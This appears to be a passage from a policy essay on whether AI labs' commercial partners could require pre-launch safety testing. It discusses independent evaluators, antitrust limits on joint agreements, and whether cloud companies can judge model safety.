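Google would profit if Anthropic launched its next model late, because Gemini competes with Claude. If Google could decide when Claude had passed enough tests, it could delay a rival's model and claim to be acting out of caution. It might also learn Anthropic's secrets from the test results. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, warned that a handful of companies must not control how the industry governs AI.

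This is a good reason for a partner not to do the testing itself. The contract could name an independent evaluator, who would tell the partner only whether the lab had completed the tests. It could also hold the lab to its own published safety policy, in the version that applied when they signed. This would address racing directly and prevent the partner from inventing requirements that suited its own products.

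Even with these protections, a lab that depends on one company for chips may agree to unfair demands. But the partners already set terms about revenue, exclusivity and access to new models, so it would be odd to worry about their power only when they used it to ask for safety tests.

### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they sell or to boycott a customer.

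A good motive may not make an agreement among competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price for the same job. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can make an exception.

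Microsoft, Amazon and Google would therefore run a serious legal risk if they agreed to withhold chips from OpenAI until it did more testing. Unfortunately, a joint refusal is the kind of refusal most likely to delay a lab for long. An agreement about how to test models would be legally safer than one about when to launch them, since courts often allow competitors to set technical standards together. The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to develop such standards, but the president's approval doesn't by itself exempt them from antitrust law.

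Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Congress could also protect safety agreements, or require every lab to run the same tests, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

Antitrust law partly excuses the partners for not slowing down together, but not for failing to act separately. Microsoft could have delayed Bing Chat or suggested a director with safety experience without consulting any competitor. A testing condition in one supplier's contract with one lab carries much less antitrust risk than a joint boycott, although a court might look harder at a contract between Google and Anthropic because they compete.

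### Can a partner judge whether a model is safe?

A cloud company that knows data centres well may still know very little about whether a new model will deceive its users. Even specialists' tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a partner that trusted a good result too much might feel free to push for a faster launch.

This excuse is much weaker now, at least for Microsoft, than it was in 2019, when there were few outside evaluators to ask. SecurityBrief Asia, a technology news site, reports that over the past year Microsoft has worked with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore on evaluating AI. Microsoft has also formed an alliance with 18 universities to look for faults in AI systems. Amazon knew whom to ask too, since it thanks METR for commenting on its safety framework.

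A partner can hire others to make the technical judgement. Microsoft hired bankers to estimate what OpenAI was worth, and it could have hired evaluators to examine how OpenAI tested its models. Even in 2019, without understanding the models, its executives could have asked who at OpenAI had the authority to stop a launch and whether that person would lose money by doing so.
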